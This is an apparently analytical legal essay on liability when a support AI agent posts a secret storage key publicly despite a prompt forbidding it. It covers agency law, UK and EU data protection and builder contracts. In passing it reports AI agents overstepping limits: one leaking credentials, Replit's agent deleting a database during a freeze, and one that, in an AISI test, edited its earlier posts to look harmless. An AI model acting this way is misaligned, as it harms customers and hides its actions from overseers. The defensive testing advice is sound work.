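US law follows a similar pattern. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the law in the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which is not binding but which courts often follow. Under the Restatement, an employee acts within the scope of employment when performing assigned work or doing something subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside that scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The previous Restatement stated outright that a forbidden act may still be within the scope.

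Under the Restatement, a business that works through an agent can also be liable for harm that results from its own negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling that agent. For example, a bus company that knowingly hired a driver who habitually raced could not use the card to prove that it had supervised him. For the retailer, the questions would be whether anyone tested the model with logs that contained keys, why the agent had a key it could read, and who was watching the public threads.

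### Is an AI agent an agent in law?

All these rules concern persons, a term that here covers companies but not software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency, in which one "person" agrees that another "person" will act on their behalf and under their control, and the second person consents. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

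In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that the vendor of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as an employer's agent (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The alleged agent was the vendor, though the ruling can give the impression that it was the tool itself.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agent has no legal personality. If a bus driver carelessly injures someone, the driver is liable, and the employer is liable along with him. An AI agent owes no legal duties, so it commits no legal wrong for which its owner could be vicariously liable.

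Taken literally, this rewards companies for replacing people with software. If a human support worker had carelessly pasted the retailer's log into the public thread, and this was a legal wrong to the customers, the retailer would owe them their $300,000 even if its managers had not been careless. If an AI agent pastes the same log, the customers have to find a person or company that was at fault.

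Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, both American law professors, object to this result in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They accept that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense, so they propose objective standards. Courts already apply these to people when they ask what a reasonable person would have done or presume that someone intended the foreseeable results of an act. The people and companies that design and use the AI would be responsible, and they could not lower their duty of care by using software in place of a human. Under this approach, it wouldn't matter whether the retailer's agent "understood" the rule about keys. If a reasonably careful support worker would have removed the key before posting the log, the agent's failure to do so would count against the retailer.

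Anat Lior goes further in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020). She would treat the AI as an agent and the person or company behind it as the principal, and hold the principal strictly liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. The AI would not need to be a legal person. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) likewise suggests that employers' liability "could plausibly be extended" to AI agents acting for "designers or users."

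But designers and users are different companies, and each could say that the agent was working for the other. A bus driver usually has one employer, whereas the retailer's agent served the retailer's customers, followed a prompt that the builder wrote and ran on a vendor's software. The retailer is the most natural principal because the agent was doing its work, but a court adopting Lior's analogy would have to explain why the builder was not also a principal. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also discourage the use of agents if companies cannot practically manage or insure the risk, though they are proposing a system that would help companies do so.

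Kolt uses agency law and economics mainly to identify what goes wrong when someone delegates work, and less to find a substitute employer. The agent has information the principal lacks, exercises discretion, may not be loyal and may pass the work on. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, but he thinks these may work poorly on software that acts very quickly and makes decisions people cannot interpret.

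This helps explain why the retailer's prompt is weaker than the bus company's card. A driver had a reason to obey the card because he could lose his job for ignoring it. The retailer cannot threaten software with dismissal. When a business replaces a worker with an agent, it is therefore reasonable to ask what enforced control it put in place of that threat.

### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

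In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published the most detailed official treatment of these questions so far. The taskforce is a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, its legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody set out to cause. The statement does not bind courts, but Whittaker, who advised on it, says in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements. He also notes that the new statement leaves out data protection law.

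In the taskforce's view, a company can't be vicariously liable for an AI agent. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable, and an AI is not a legal person. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. If one of the retailer's engineers carelessly gave the agent a readable key, the retailer could be liable for the engineer's mistake. If the contractor's engineer did it, the contractor could be liable.

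Ordinary negligence covers most of the remaining cases. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable." Much depends on the system's abilities and limits, how autonomous it is, and how much supervision it received or should have received. On this view, stressing that the agent acted on its own would not help the retailer, because a court would expect more supervision of an agent that was given more freedom.

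The retailer might also argue that the agent's decision to post the log broke the chain of causation between any earlier carelessness and the harm. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the taskforce answers this argument by comparing an autonomous AI to a child. Courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. In a British case from 1955, a small boy wandered out of a nursery school onto a road, and a lorry driver died while swerving to avoid him. The council that ran the school was liable for letting the boy get out.

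The sources differ on the remaining issue, foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues argue that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. Mandagere reads the taskforce as more favorable to defendants, because a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

The result may depend on how broadly a court describes the failure. The retailer's agent only repeated a secret that it had read, which was plainly foreseeable by 2026. The retailer would have a better argument if the agent had pieced a key together from fragments in several harmless files. But if courts described every failure as "the AI did something unexpected", every failure would be foreseeable and the taskforce's exception would never apply.

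Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone. Developers and deployers are similarly unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless it was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. In the retailer's case, the agent had already published the key before the stranger misused it. The retailer could rely more directly on the knife comparison if the stranger had tricked the agent into handing over the key. Customers would reply that the retailer could have prevented the leak by keeping the key where the agent couldn't read it.

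The taskforce also recognises "non-delegable" duties, which a party cannot escape by giving the work to someone or something else. Mishcon de Reya's examples are an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. A party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI's use. The examples do not include looking after customers' records, so the retailer's customers probably could not rely on this rule.

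### When the retailer was careful

These approaches give similar answers if the retailer relied on the prompt alone, but differ more if it took proper precautions. Suppose the retailer had used a key with narrow permissions, tested a filter on its logs and monitored the threads, and the key leaked through a fault that no reasonable check would have found. The table compares the customers' chances of winning a claim against the retailer in the two versions, assuming their losses are of a kind the law compensates.

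| Approach | Retailer relied on the prompt | Retailer took proper precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Lior's analogy with employers | Retailer liable | Retailer probably still liable |
| Ayres and Balkin's objective standards | Retailer probably liable | Depends on whether the court judges the agent's post or the retailer's precautions |
| Restatement rule on supervision, by analogy | Retailer probably liable | Retailer probably not liable |
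| UK taskforce's negligence approach | Retailer probably liable | Retailer probably not liable |

AB 316 would not change any of these answers. It would only stop the retailer from offering the agent's autonomy as a defence.

The choice of theory could decide whether the careful retailer's customers recover anything. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's general rule that, without fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls," so the customers would bear their own losses unless data protection law gave them a separate claim. Lior's approach would shift those losses to the business that chose to use the agent. The best argument for her view is that the law already treats a careful employer this way when a worker makes a mistake. However, no court or legislature appears to have adopted her approach for AI agents, which is the strongest objection to it.

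### The instruction as evidence

Where liability depends on carelessness, the retailer can still use its instruction as evidence of care, since writing one is better than doing nothing. A small shop might even persuade a court that the instruction was all anyone could expect of it.

The retailer would first have to prove that the instruction existed and that the model received it. Air Canada lost one of its arguments because it described the terms of its contract without producing them. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises companies to think early about preserving audit logs and test records. Mandagere explains that when a defendant's own breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, English courts may view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests that this approach could apply to a developer that failed to record inputs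 it should have recorded.

Even a well-documented instruction can count against the company that wrote it, because a company that writes "never reveal keys" must realise that the agent might reveal one. Similarly, the bus company probably printed its card because drivers were inclined to race. If the retailer produced the prompt as evidence, it would help its customers prove that it had foreseen the leak. It would then have to explain why it relied on an instruction to prevent a danger it knew about, when it could have filtered the log or kept the key out of the agent's reach.

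## What does the business running the agent owe to the people harmed?

The retailer's 40,000 customers could claim their $300,000 from the retailer mainly in negligence or under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In negligence, they would have to prove that the retailer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a loss the law lets them recover. The GDPR, which also covers foreign companies that offer goods to people in the EU, is easier for them because the retailer has to prove that its security was appropriate. Customers might also have a contract claim if the wording of the retailer's terms promised to keep their data safe.

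### The duty to look after customers' data

Courts disagree about whether a business that holds people's data owes them a duty in negligence to keep it safe. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), employees of a Pennsylvania medical centre alleged that thieves had stolen the personal data of about 62,000 current and former staff and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court held that the employer owed them reasonable care. The employer had required them to supply the data and, they alleged, had stored it on an internet-connected system without adequate protection. The retailer's customers could similarly argue that they had to supply their details to place an order.

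The English High Court reached the opposite result in *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), after hackers attacked an electronics retailer. It dismissed a customer's negligence claim because data protection legislation already imposed security duties on the company, and the judge saw no need to add another. The retailer's English customers would therefore do better to rely on data protection law.

Both companies had failed to keep hackers out, but the retailer's own agent published the key. This difference helps the customers' case because courts are more likely to find a duty when a defendant creates a danger than when it fails to stop someone else from causing harm.

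### Was the instruction reasonable care?

Courts decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the burden of preventing it. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely do the arithmetic, but it is useful here.

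A filter that removes keys from logs can be worth buying even if thieves rarely exploit leaked keys. Suppose the filter would cost the retailer $20,000 a year, the agent would otherwise leak ten keys a year, and each exploited leak would cost customers $300,000. If thieves exploited one leak in 150, the expected annual loss would be 10 × 1/150 × $300,000, or $20,000, which equals the cost of the filter. If they exploited a larger share, the filter would be worth buying. These figures are invented and assume that the filter catches every key.

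Published guidance can also help a court decide what a careful business would have done. It isn't binding, and a defendant can argue that its standards are too demanding, but it is evidence of what companies knew and what the industry considered practical. IMDA's Singapore framework is especially useful because it deals directly with the choice between prompts and other controls. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), an announcement by the digital ministry, MDDI, describes the framework as guidance for organisations. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June.

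IMDA tells companies to give an agent only the access its task requires, and generally to limit that access to a set time or session. If a company restricts the agent with a prompt or another less reliable method, IMDA recommends adding monitoring or human review. It also recommends human approval before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending communications. The retailer did none of this. Its key let a stranger run up cloud charges as well as read files, the key worked until someone cancelled it, and the agent posted publicly without approval.

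The framework also includes companies' accounts of their own agents, which make it harder to argue that the safer designs are impractical. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, runs its monthly payroll with an agent that receives only reference codes, never salaries or bank details. Separate hardware checks each action against limits set by a human resources director. Stability Solutions treats its public-facing agent more strictly than its internal ones. It gives the agent a specially selected dataset, and employees vet messages from outsiders before the agent reads them. Stability also uses written rules against disclosing secrets, so its example supports combining instructions with other controls.

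The retailer could reply that IMDA accepts some risk will always remain, and says model-based safeguards can work best when a fixed rule cannot easily define the danger, as with harmful content. But many keys have a recognisable format, so a filter can often find them. The retailer could also object that a court outside Singapore has no reason to hold it to Singapore's guidance. Customers would answer that they cite the framework only to show what the industry knew, and that security organisations elsewhere gave similar advice.

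The date of the leak also matters, because customers could not use later guidance to show what the retailer should have known at the time. For the February 2026 leak, they could not cite IMDA's overview of how to choose between prompts and system-level controls, which was added in version 1.5, but they could cite OWASP's 2025 warning. For a leak after the summer of 2026, they could also cite an August alert in which the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to treat agents "like the ultimate pen test of your literal instructions" (a pen test, or penetration test, is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses).

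The retailer's best argument is that it paid a professional $150,000 to build the agent. A business without technical staff can act reasonably by choosing a competent contractor and relying on its work. The argument would be persuasive if the retailer had asked how the agent stored keys and the builder had assured it that the model could not see them. It would be much weaker if the retailer had issued the key itself, knew that the agent posted in public, and never asked how the key was protected. IMDA tells companies to ask outside suppliers for features such as narrowly scoped keys and logs of the agent's actions, and to consider restricting the agent's access to sensitive data if the supplier can't provide them.

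### Would better precautions have stopped the thief?

Customers must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented their loss. A narrower key might not have done so, because the agent needed to read order files. If those files contained the customers' records, a key limited to them would still have let the stranger copy the records. That key would mainly have prevented the $90,000 in cloud charges, which are the retailer's own loss. A key that opened only one order at a time would have protected nearly all the customers.

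A short-lived key would have helped only if it had expired before the stranger finished copying the records. If the key had lasted an hour, and the stranger had found it after ten minutes and copied everything in the remaining 50, the customers could not blame their loss on the retailer's use of a permanent key. A filter that removed the key from the log or the post would have prevented the whole loss. The customers should therefore base their case mainly on the missing filter, even though security guidance often gives more attention to limiting access.

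The retailer might then argue that the thief caused the loss. US courts often reject this argument when the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The main reason to protect a key is that someone might steal and use it, so the theft shouldn't relieve the retailer of responsibility. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court also refused to let the thieves' crimes excuse the employer, because its alleged failures had created the opportunity for them.

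English courts are more reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrong. One exception can make a defendant liable for creating a source of danger that others could foreseeably exploit. A working key on a public page seems to fit that exception well. The retailer would have a better defence if the stranger had instead used a previously unknown flaw to extract the key.

Lior's proposal to treat the agent like an employee would not remove these questions about causation. Even under strict liability, a customer would have to show that the leak caused the loss.

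### Losses that negligence may not cover

The last obstacle to a negligence claim is the kind of harm. A customer who pays for credit monitoring or loses money to a fraudster has suffered no injury or property damage, so the loss is purely economic. Courts often refuse to compensate such losses because one careless act can cost very many people money, and liability could be far out of proportion to the mistake. US courts also use the economic loss rule to keep parties to a contract from using negligence law to change the terms they agreed to.

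The rule varies from state to state. In *Dittman*, the employer argued that it barred the claim, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that employees could recover purely financial losses because the duty to protect their data did not come from a contract. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), a federal appeals court applying Illinois and Missouri law rejected claims by banks that had paid to reissue cards and reimburse customers after hackers stole card data from a grocery chain. The court limited the banks to the remedies in the contracts that govern card payments.

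The two cases suggest that victims of the same leak may get different results. In a state that follows Pennsylvania's approach, a customer who had to give the retailer personal data has a fairly strong argument for an exception, while a bank that pays to replace customers' cards has a weaker one, especially if the card network's rules already provide for compensation.

Damages for worry are even harder to win. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the mere risk of future harm is not enough to sue for damages in federal court. Customers whose data had been copied but not yet misused would therefore need to show some other concrete harm, such as one resembling a traditional invasion of privacy. State courts may be more flexible.

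### Who is responsible under the GDPR?

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. The retailer is a controller because it decided to use an agent to answer customers and let the agent read their orders. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers would normally be a processor. A model developer that receives the customers' data might also be a processor, but if it used the data for its own purposes, it would become a controller for that use. A builder that configured the agent but never handled the data might be neither.

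Secure Agentics, a newsletter on agent security, applies this reasoning to an incident in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes to a software project. Secure Agentics argues that if the customer had been a British financial firm and the database had held personal data, the regulator would have pursued the firm as controller, and Replit would have been a processor at most. An investigation probably would have started with the firm, but a processor has its own security duties and can be liable for breaching them.

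Under Article 28, the retailer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. Its contract with each processor must require the processor to follow the retailer's documented instructions. Writing "never reveal keys" in a prompt does not satisfy this requirement, because the instructions must be given to the processor as a company. Article 32 requires both the retailer, as controller, and its processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost.

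Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable if it breached its own duties under the regulation or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions. When both are liable for the same damage, the person harmed can claim the full amount from either, and the two can divide it between themselves later.

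Data protection authorities began publishing their views on agents in late 2025 and continued in 2026. According to Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) issued a report on 8 January, and Spain's authority issued guidance on 18 February, as did Turkey's on 12 March. Digital Policy Alert's *France* records a July note from the French authority and France's AI and Digital Council.

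These documents don't remove responsibility from the business that uses the agent, but they say it is hard to assign. Secure Agentics quotes the ICO as expecting organisations to "demonstrate dynamic oversight", meaning supervision that continues while the agent runs. The ICO also doubted that leaving governance to end users would always work, and suggested that suppliers might eventually have to build in stronger controls before release. A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026) reports the Spanish authority's view that an agent's autonomy makes it harder to determine who is responsible, so each company's role needs specific analysis. The retailer's own role is simple to analyse, but its suppliers' roles are harder.

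### Proving that the security was appropriate

In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained how to judge a controller's security. Hackers had broken into the Bulgarian tax agency's computers and published data on more than 6 million people. One of those people sued the agency for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that someone would misuse her data, blackmail her or kidnap her. The agency replied that it had taken all necessary precautions and could not be responsible for a criminal attack.

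The court held that a breach does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate. The GDPR requires a controller to take measures suited to the risk, not to prevent every breach. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. A national court must assess the likelihood and severity of the risks, then decide whether the measures suited them, taking into account the technology available and its cost.

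The retailer would find it hard to pass this test with a prompt. The CJEU said that judges must examine the measures themselves, including how the controller applied them and their practical effects, and not just how it intended to meet its duties. The prompt's line about never revealing keys is good evidence of the retailer's intent. To show a practical effect, the retailer would need something like test results in which the agent handled logs containing keys and did not repeat them. Even then, it would have to explain why it had not used a filter.

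A retailer that had used narrow keys, a tested filter and monitoring could succeed if an unforeseeable fault defeated them, but it would have difficulty proving what happened. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their records alone would show an agent's instructions, model, credentials and approvals, and which records would still exist after 90 days. It also warns about letting agents alter records that investigators may later need. In a test that the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026, an agent edited its earlier public activity to make it look harmless. If the retailer's agent could delete its own posts and the retailer kept no other copy, the missing evidence would hurt the retailer more than the customers, because the retailer has the burden of proof.

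The GDPR also doesn't automatically excuse a business because a criminal stole the data. The court held that a controller is responsible for a criminal's breach if it made the breach possible by neglecting its data protection duties. The controller can still avoid liability by proving that its failure did not cause the damage. For example, if the stranger had obtained the same records through another company's system before the agent posted the key, the retailer's poor key security would not have caused the harm.

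The ruling also helps customers who have lost no money. Fear that someone will misuse personal data can count as damage if the fear is well founded and the claimant proves it. The retailer's customers know that a stranger deliberately copied their records, so their fear is easier to justify than if the data had only been exposed. If 400 of them, 1% of the total, each won the €510 that the Bulgarian claimant sought, the retailer would owe €204,000.

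### When the one who disobeyed is software

Four months later, the CJEU considered *GP v juris GmbH* (2024), case C-741/21. A German lawyer had told the controller, the legal database company juris, to stop using his data for marketing. It sent him more advertising leaflets anyway, including one after he had complained about the first two. Juris said it had a system for handling such objections and partly blamed the delay on an employee who had not followed instructions.

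The court held that it is not a sufficient defence for a controller to prove that it gave an instruction and someone ignored it, because a controller has to make sure that its employees apply its instructions correctly. The court reasoned that allowing this defence would deprive the right to compensation of much of its effect. The controller must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties caused the damage.

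The judgment does not literally cover an AI agent. The court relied on Article 29, which concerns a "person acting under the authority" of a controller, and Article 32(4), which requires controllers to make sure that any "natural person" (a human being) with access to data follows instructions. The retailer could therefore argue that the ruling applies only to human workers.

The argument would probably not help the retailer much. Article 82 exempts a controller only if it can show that it was not responsible, and the court decides this by looking at the controller's own security failures. Those failures are the same whether a person or a program pasted the log. The agent is also part of the technical system that the retailer chose for processing customers' data, so the general security duty in Article 32 covers how the retailer restricts the agent. It would be strange if a company could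 escape liability by giving software an instruction when giving an employee the same instruction would not be enough. The court does not appear to have settled the point, so this remains an argument by analogy.

The wording could still matter in a close case. Customers could not directly invoke the duty to make sure that a natural person follows instructions, so they would have to rely on the general duty to take appropriate measures. That duty lets the retailer cite cost and the state of the art in its defense. A retailer that had taken every reasonable precaution might therefore find it slightly easier to defend itself when an agent disobeys instructions than when an employee does.

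Taylor Wessing's *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024) suggests that a controller might also avoid liability if an employee acted outside their duties and on their own account, though the court did not have to consider that situation. It resembles the Morrisons case, but the retailer's agent cannot act on its own account. If a stranger had taken control of the agent, the CJEU's rule on criminal attacks would fit better.

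The retailer might instead argue that its processor disobeyed. The lawyers Ravia and Hammer explain that regulators can't fine a controller for a processor's wrongdoing if the processor acted for its own purposes or contrary to the controller's instructions. This rule could protect the retailer from a fine if the vendor had secretly used the customers' records to train a model. It applies poorly to the leaked key, because the vendor was running the agent for the retailer's purposes and the retailer's own choice to rely on a prompt contributed to the leak. The rule also concerns fines, while the customers are seeking compensation.

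These two CJEU rulings do not bind British courts, because the court decided them after the UK left the EU. British judges may take them into account when interpreting the UK's version of the GDPR, which has very similar provisions on security and compensation.

### When does a leaked credential require notice?

The GDPR requires a controller to report some leaks even if nobody sues. Under Article 33, the retailer must notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must do so within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, if feasible. A processor that discovers a breach must inform the controller without undue delay. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell them as well.

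The storage key is not personal data about any customer. A personal data breach occurs when a security failure leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. If the retailer noticed the post, cancelled the key and confirmed from reliable logs that nobody had used it, it probably had nothing to report. Without those logs, it could not safely assume that the records were untouched. The 72-hour reporting period would certainly have begun once the retailer learned that the stranger had copied them.

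Every US state has a breach notification law, and the definitions differ. California's main provision, section 1798.82 of the Civil Code, requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorised person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or when the business reasonably believes this has happened. "Personal information" has a narrow meaning here. It includes a name together with an item such as a social security number, driver's licence number, medical information, or a card number with any code needed to use it. It also includes a username or email address together with a password or security answer that would open an online account.

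A business may therefore have to notify a customer just because their password leaked, but a leaked database key usually doesn't create that duty by itself. If the agent had posted one Californian customer's email address and password and a stranger had seen them, the retailer would have had to notify that customer even if nobody had logged in. If the agent posts a storage key, the retailer's duty to notify depends on what data someone uses the key to take.

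California also requires notice when someone acquires encrypted personal information along with a key or security credential that could make it readable. Many cloud services encrypt stored files but decrypt them automatically for anyone with valid credentials. If the retailer used such a service, the stranger would receive readable files, and the retailer could not avoid giving notice by saying that the stored versions were encrypted.

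The table applies these rules to four versions of the leak, assuming that the affected people are covered by the law in each column.

| What happened | GDPR | California section 1798.82 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent posted the storage key, and reliable logs show nobody used it | Probably no report | No notice |
| A stranger copied names, addresses and lists of purchases | Report to the authority unless risk is unlikely | No notice |
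| A stranger copied names with card numbers and security codes | Report to the authority, and probably tell customers | Notice to customers |
| The agent posted a customer's email address and password, and a stranger saw them | Report to the authority unless risk is unlikely, and perhaps tell the customer | Notice to the customer |

Since January 2026, California has generally required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. If a business must notify more than 500 residents, it must also send a sample notice to the state's attorney general within 15 days of notifying them.

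California's section 1798.150 lets consumers sue a business if someone steals or discloses certain unencrypted personal information because the business failed to maintain reasonable security. An email address with a working password also qualifies. Damages are $100 to $750 per person for each incident, adjusted for inflation, or the person's actual loss if that is greater. The section covers only businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $26.6 million in annual revenue.

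These fixed amounts could let customers claim more than they lost. Suppose 5,000 of the retailer's customers live in California and the stranger copied their names and usable card details. At the unadjusted rates, they could seek between $500,000 and $3.75 million, even though all 40,000 customers together lost only $300,000. If the files contained only names, addresses and purchases, the 5,000 Californians could claim nothing under this section.

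The Californian customers would still have to prove that the retailer's security was unreasonable, so the missing filter would matter here too. Before seeking the fixed damages, a customer must normally give the retailer 30 days to cure the violation. Installing the filter after the breach would not count as a cure.

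## What does the builder of an agent owe its customer under their contract?

If the retailer pays its customers' claims, the leak will have cost it $600,000. To recover any of that from the contractor that built the agent, the retailer would normally have to show that the builder broke a promise in their contract. If the builder promised only to work carefully, the retailer must prove that it was careless. If the builder promised that the agent would disclose no credentials, a single leak breaches the contract, however careful the builder was.

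According to Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce sees "no special difficulty" in applying contract law to contracts about AI. English cases about fire equipment and wind farms are therefore a reasonable guide to what the builder owes.

### Careful work or a promised result

In 2003 the owners of a British sweet factory hired the security company ADT to install a system to put out fires in their popcorn machinery. The disputed part of the contract was worth about £9,000. A fire destroyed most of the factory in 2005, and the owners claimed more than £100 million, according to the High Court's *Trebor Bassett Holdings Ltd & Anor v ADT Fire and Security Plc* (2011). The judge found that ADT had not designed the system with reasonable skill and care, but he cut the damages by 75% because the owners were also at fault.

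The owners appealed, arguing that ADT had guaranteed the system would succeed. A guarantee would have spared them the 75% cut, because English law allows that reduction only when the contractual duty is one of care. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument, according to *Professional appointments*, a note on the appeal by the law firm CMS. Only very clear words would have shown that ADT had promised to put out every fire, since professionals rarely accept that kind of liability.

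A wind farm builder lost a similar argument. The energy company E.ON required MT Højgaard to follow an international standard when designing the foundations for two offshore wind farms, but one value in the standard was wrong by a factor of about ten. The foundations soon failed, and the repairs cost €26.25 million. The contract's technical requirements also required the design to "ensure a lifetime of twenty years". The UK Supreme Court held the builder liable in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK* (2017). A contractor that agrees to meet a target generally takes the risk that the customer's chosen design cannot meet it.

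The judges noticed that the twenty-year requirement could promise either that the foundations would last twenty years or only that the design could objectively be expected to last that long. They did not have to choose, because the foundations satisfied neither reading. "The agent must not disclose credentials" is ambiguous in the same way, and a court might also treat it as a goal that the builder must pursue with care. The table applies each reading to two versions of the leak.

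| What the builder promised | The builder relied on the prompt | The builder took proper precautions, but a hidden fault released the key |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable skill and care | Probably a breach | Probably no breach |
| A design that can be expected to prevent disclosure | Breach | Breach if the fault made the design unsound, even if nobody could have known |
| No disclosure | Breach | Breach |

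The builder would compare the sentence to a promise to put out every fire, which no sensible professional would make. The retailer would answer that keeping one key out of public threads is a much narrower task, which a builder can achieve by hiding the key from the model. The retailer has the better argument if the sentence appears in a list of binding specifications, but the builder does if it appears in a general description of the project.

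How the contract is read also affects how much the builder owes. If a court applied the same 75% cut to the retailer's $600,000, a builder that had promised only to take care would owe $150,000. A builder that had promised that the credential would not be disclosed would owe the full amount, subject to any liability cap.

### When the contract is silent

In England, section 13 of the *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* requires a business supplying a service to use "reasonable care and skill", even if the contract does not mention it. HCR Law's *Spring inspection* (2026) points out that the term applies unless the parties expressly exclude it.

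The Act also implies stricter terms about the quality of goods and their fitness for purpose. The factory owners tried to use these against ADT, but the court held that they had bought design skill for a bespoke system. The retailer's agent is bespoke too, so an English court would probably treat the builder's work the same way. The retailer could still argue that its contract contains an unwritten promise of fitness for purpose. Mills & Reeve's *Beware of implied terms* (2021) warns professionals that the common law sometimes adds one where circumstances justify it.

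In the United States, what the builder owes depends largely on whether it supplied goods or a service. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods. Under Article 2, the law treats the seller as promising that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows the buyer's particular purpose and the buyer relies on the seller's judgement, the law also treats the seller as promising that the goods suit that purpose. The buyer can enforce either promise without proving carelessness, but sellers can usually disclaim both.

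US courts disagree about whether software counts as goods or services. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated it as goods. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith Oil* (1986), an Indiana appeals court held that a contract to write a custom program was for services and required the programmers to show the ordinary skill of their trade. When a contract includes both, courts commonly ask which part predominates.

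The retailer paid the builder $150,000 mostly for labour and pays the vendor separately for the software, so its contract with the builder looks like one for services. If the builder had sold it a finished agent with an hour of setup, the retailer would have a better case for treating the agent as goods. Even then, a court might hesitate if the agent ran only on someone else's servers and the retailer never received a copy.

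### What a careful builder would do

Under a duty of skill and care, the retailer has to show what a competent builder would have done differently. Published security guidance and the test results support five expectations:

- **Keep credentials away from the model.** OWASP tells developers to store them in systems that the model does not directly access.
- **Limit permissions.** Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with the least access it needs. The agent that posts in public threads would then not be the one that reads the retailer's storage.
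- **Test for disclosure.** The builder should put fake keys in logs, files and error messages, and check whether the agent repeats them during ordinary work and under attack.
- **Warn the customer in writing.** The retailer needs to know that the rule in the prompt makes a leak less likely but cannot prevent one.
- **Hand over the records.** Without the logs, the prompt and a list of the agent's permissions, the retailer can neither investigate a leak nor maintain the agent after the builder leaves.

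The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* says that the guidance, written with foreign partners, is for developers and vendors as well as operators, so the builder could not easily dismiss the advice as meant for someone else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), summarising the same guidance, recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Giving a new agent a live storage key and letting it post in public is hard to reconcile with that recommendation.

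Testing needs care because a builder that checks only one kind of fake page can miss a larger weakness. Ahmed and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave account details to 9.4% of fake pages with a misspelled domain, but to 90.6% of fake pages with the right domain and an unencrypted connection.

A small number of tests can also miss a rare leak. The agent in the earlier example leaks a key from one log in every thousand, or about ten keys a year. If each result is independent, its chance of handling n test logs without a leak is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 90% for 100 logs. The builder would need about 3,000 logs without a leak to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a thousand, and even that rate is too high for this retailer. A careful builder would therefore add a filter rather than rely on better test results for the prompt.

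The duty to warn can apply even when the customer chose the dangerous method. In *Plant Construction v Clive Adams Associates* (2000), Ford's engineer told a subcontractor how to support a roof during building work. The subcontractor knew the supports were inadequate, and part of the roof collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that the subcontractor's duty of skill and care included warning about a danger it had recognised. The builder of the retailer's agent knows more than the retailer about how models handle instructions, so it should likewise give a warning if the retailer thinks a line in the prompt will protect the key.

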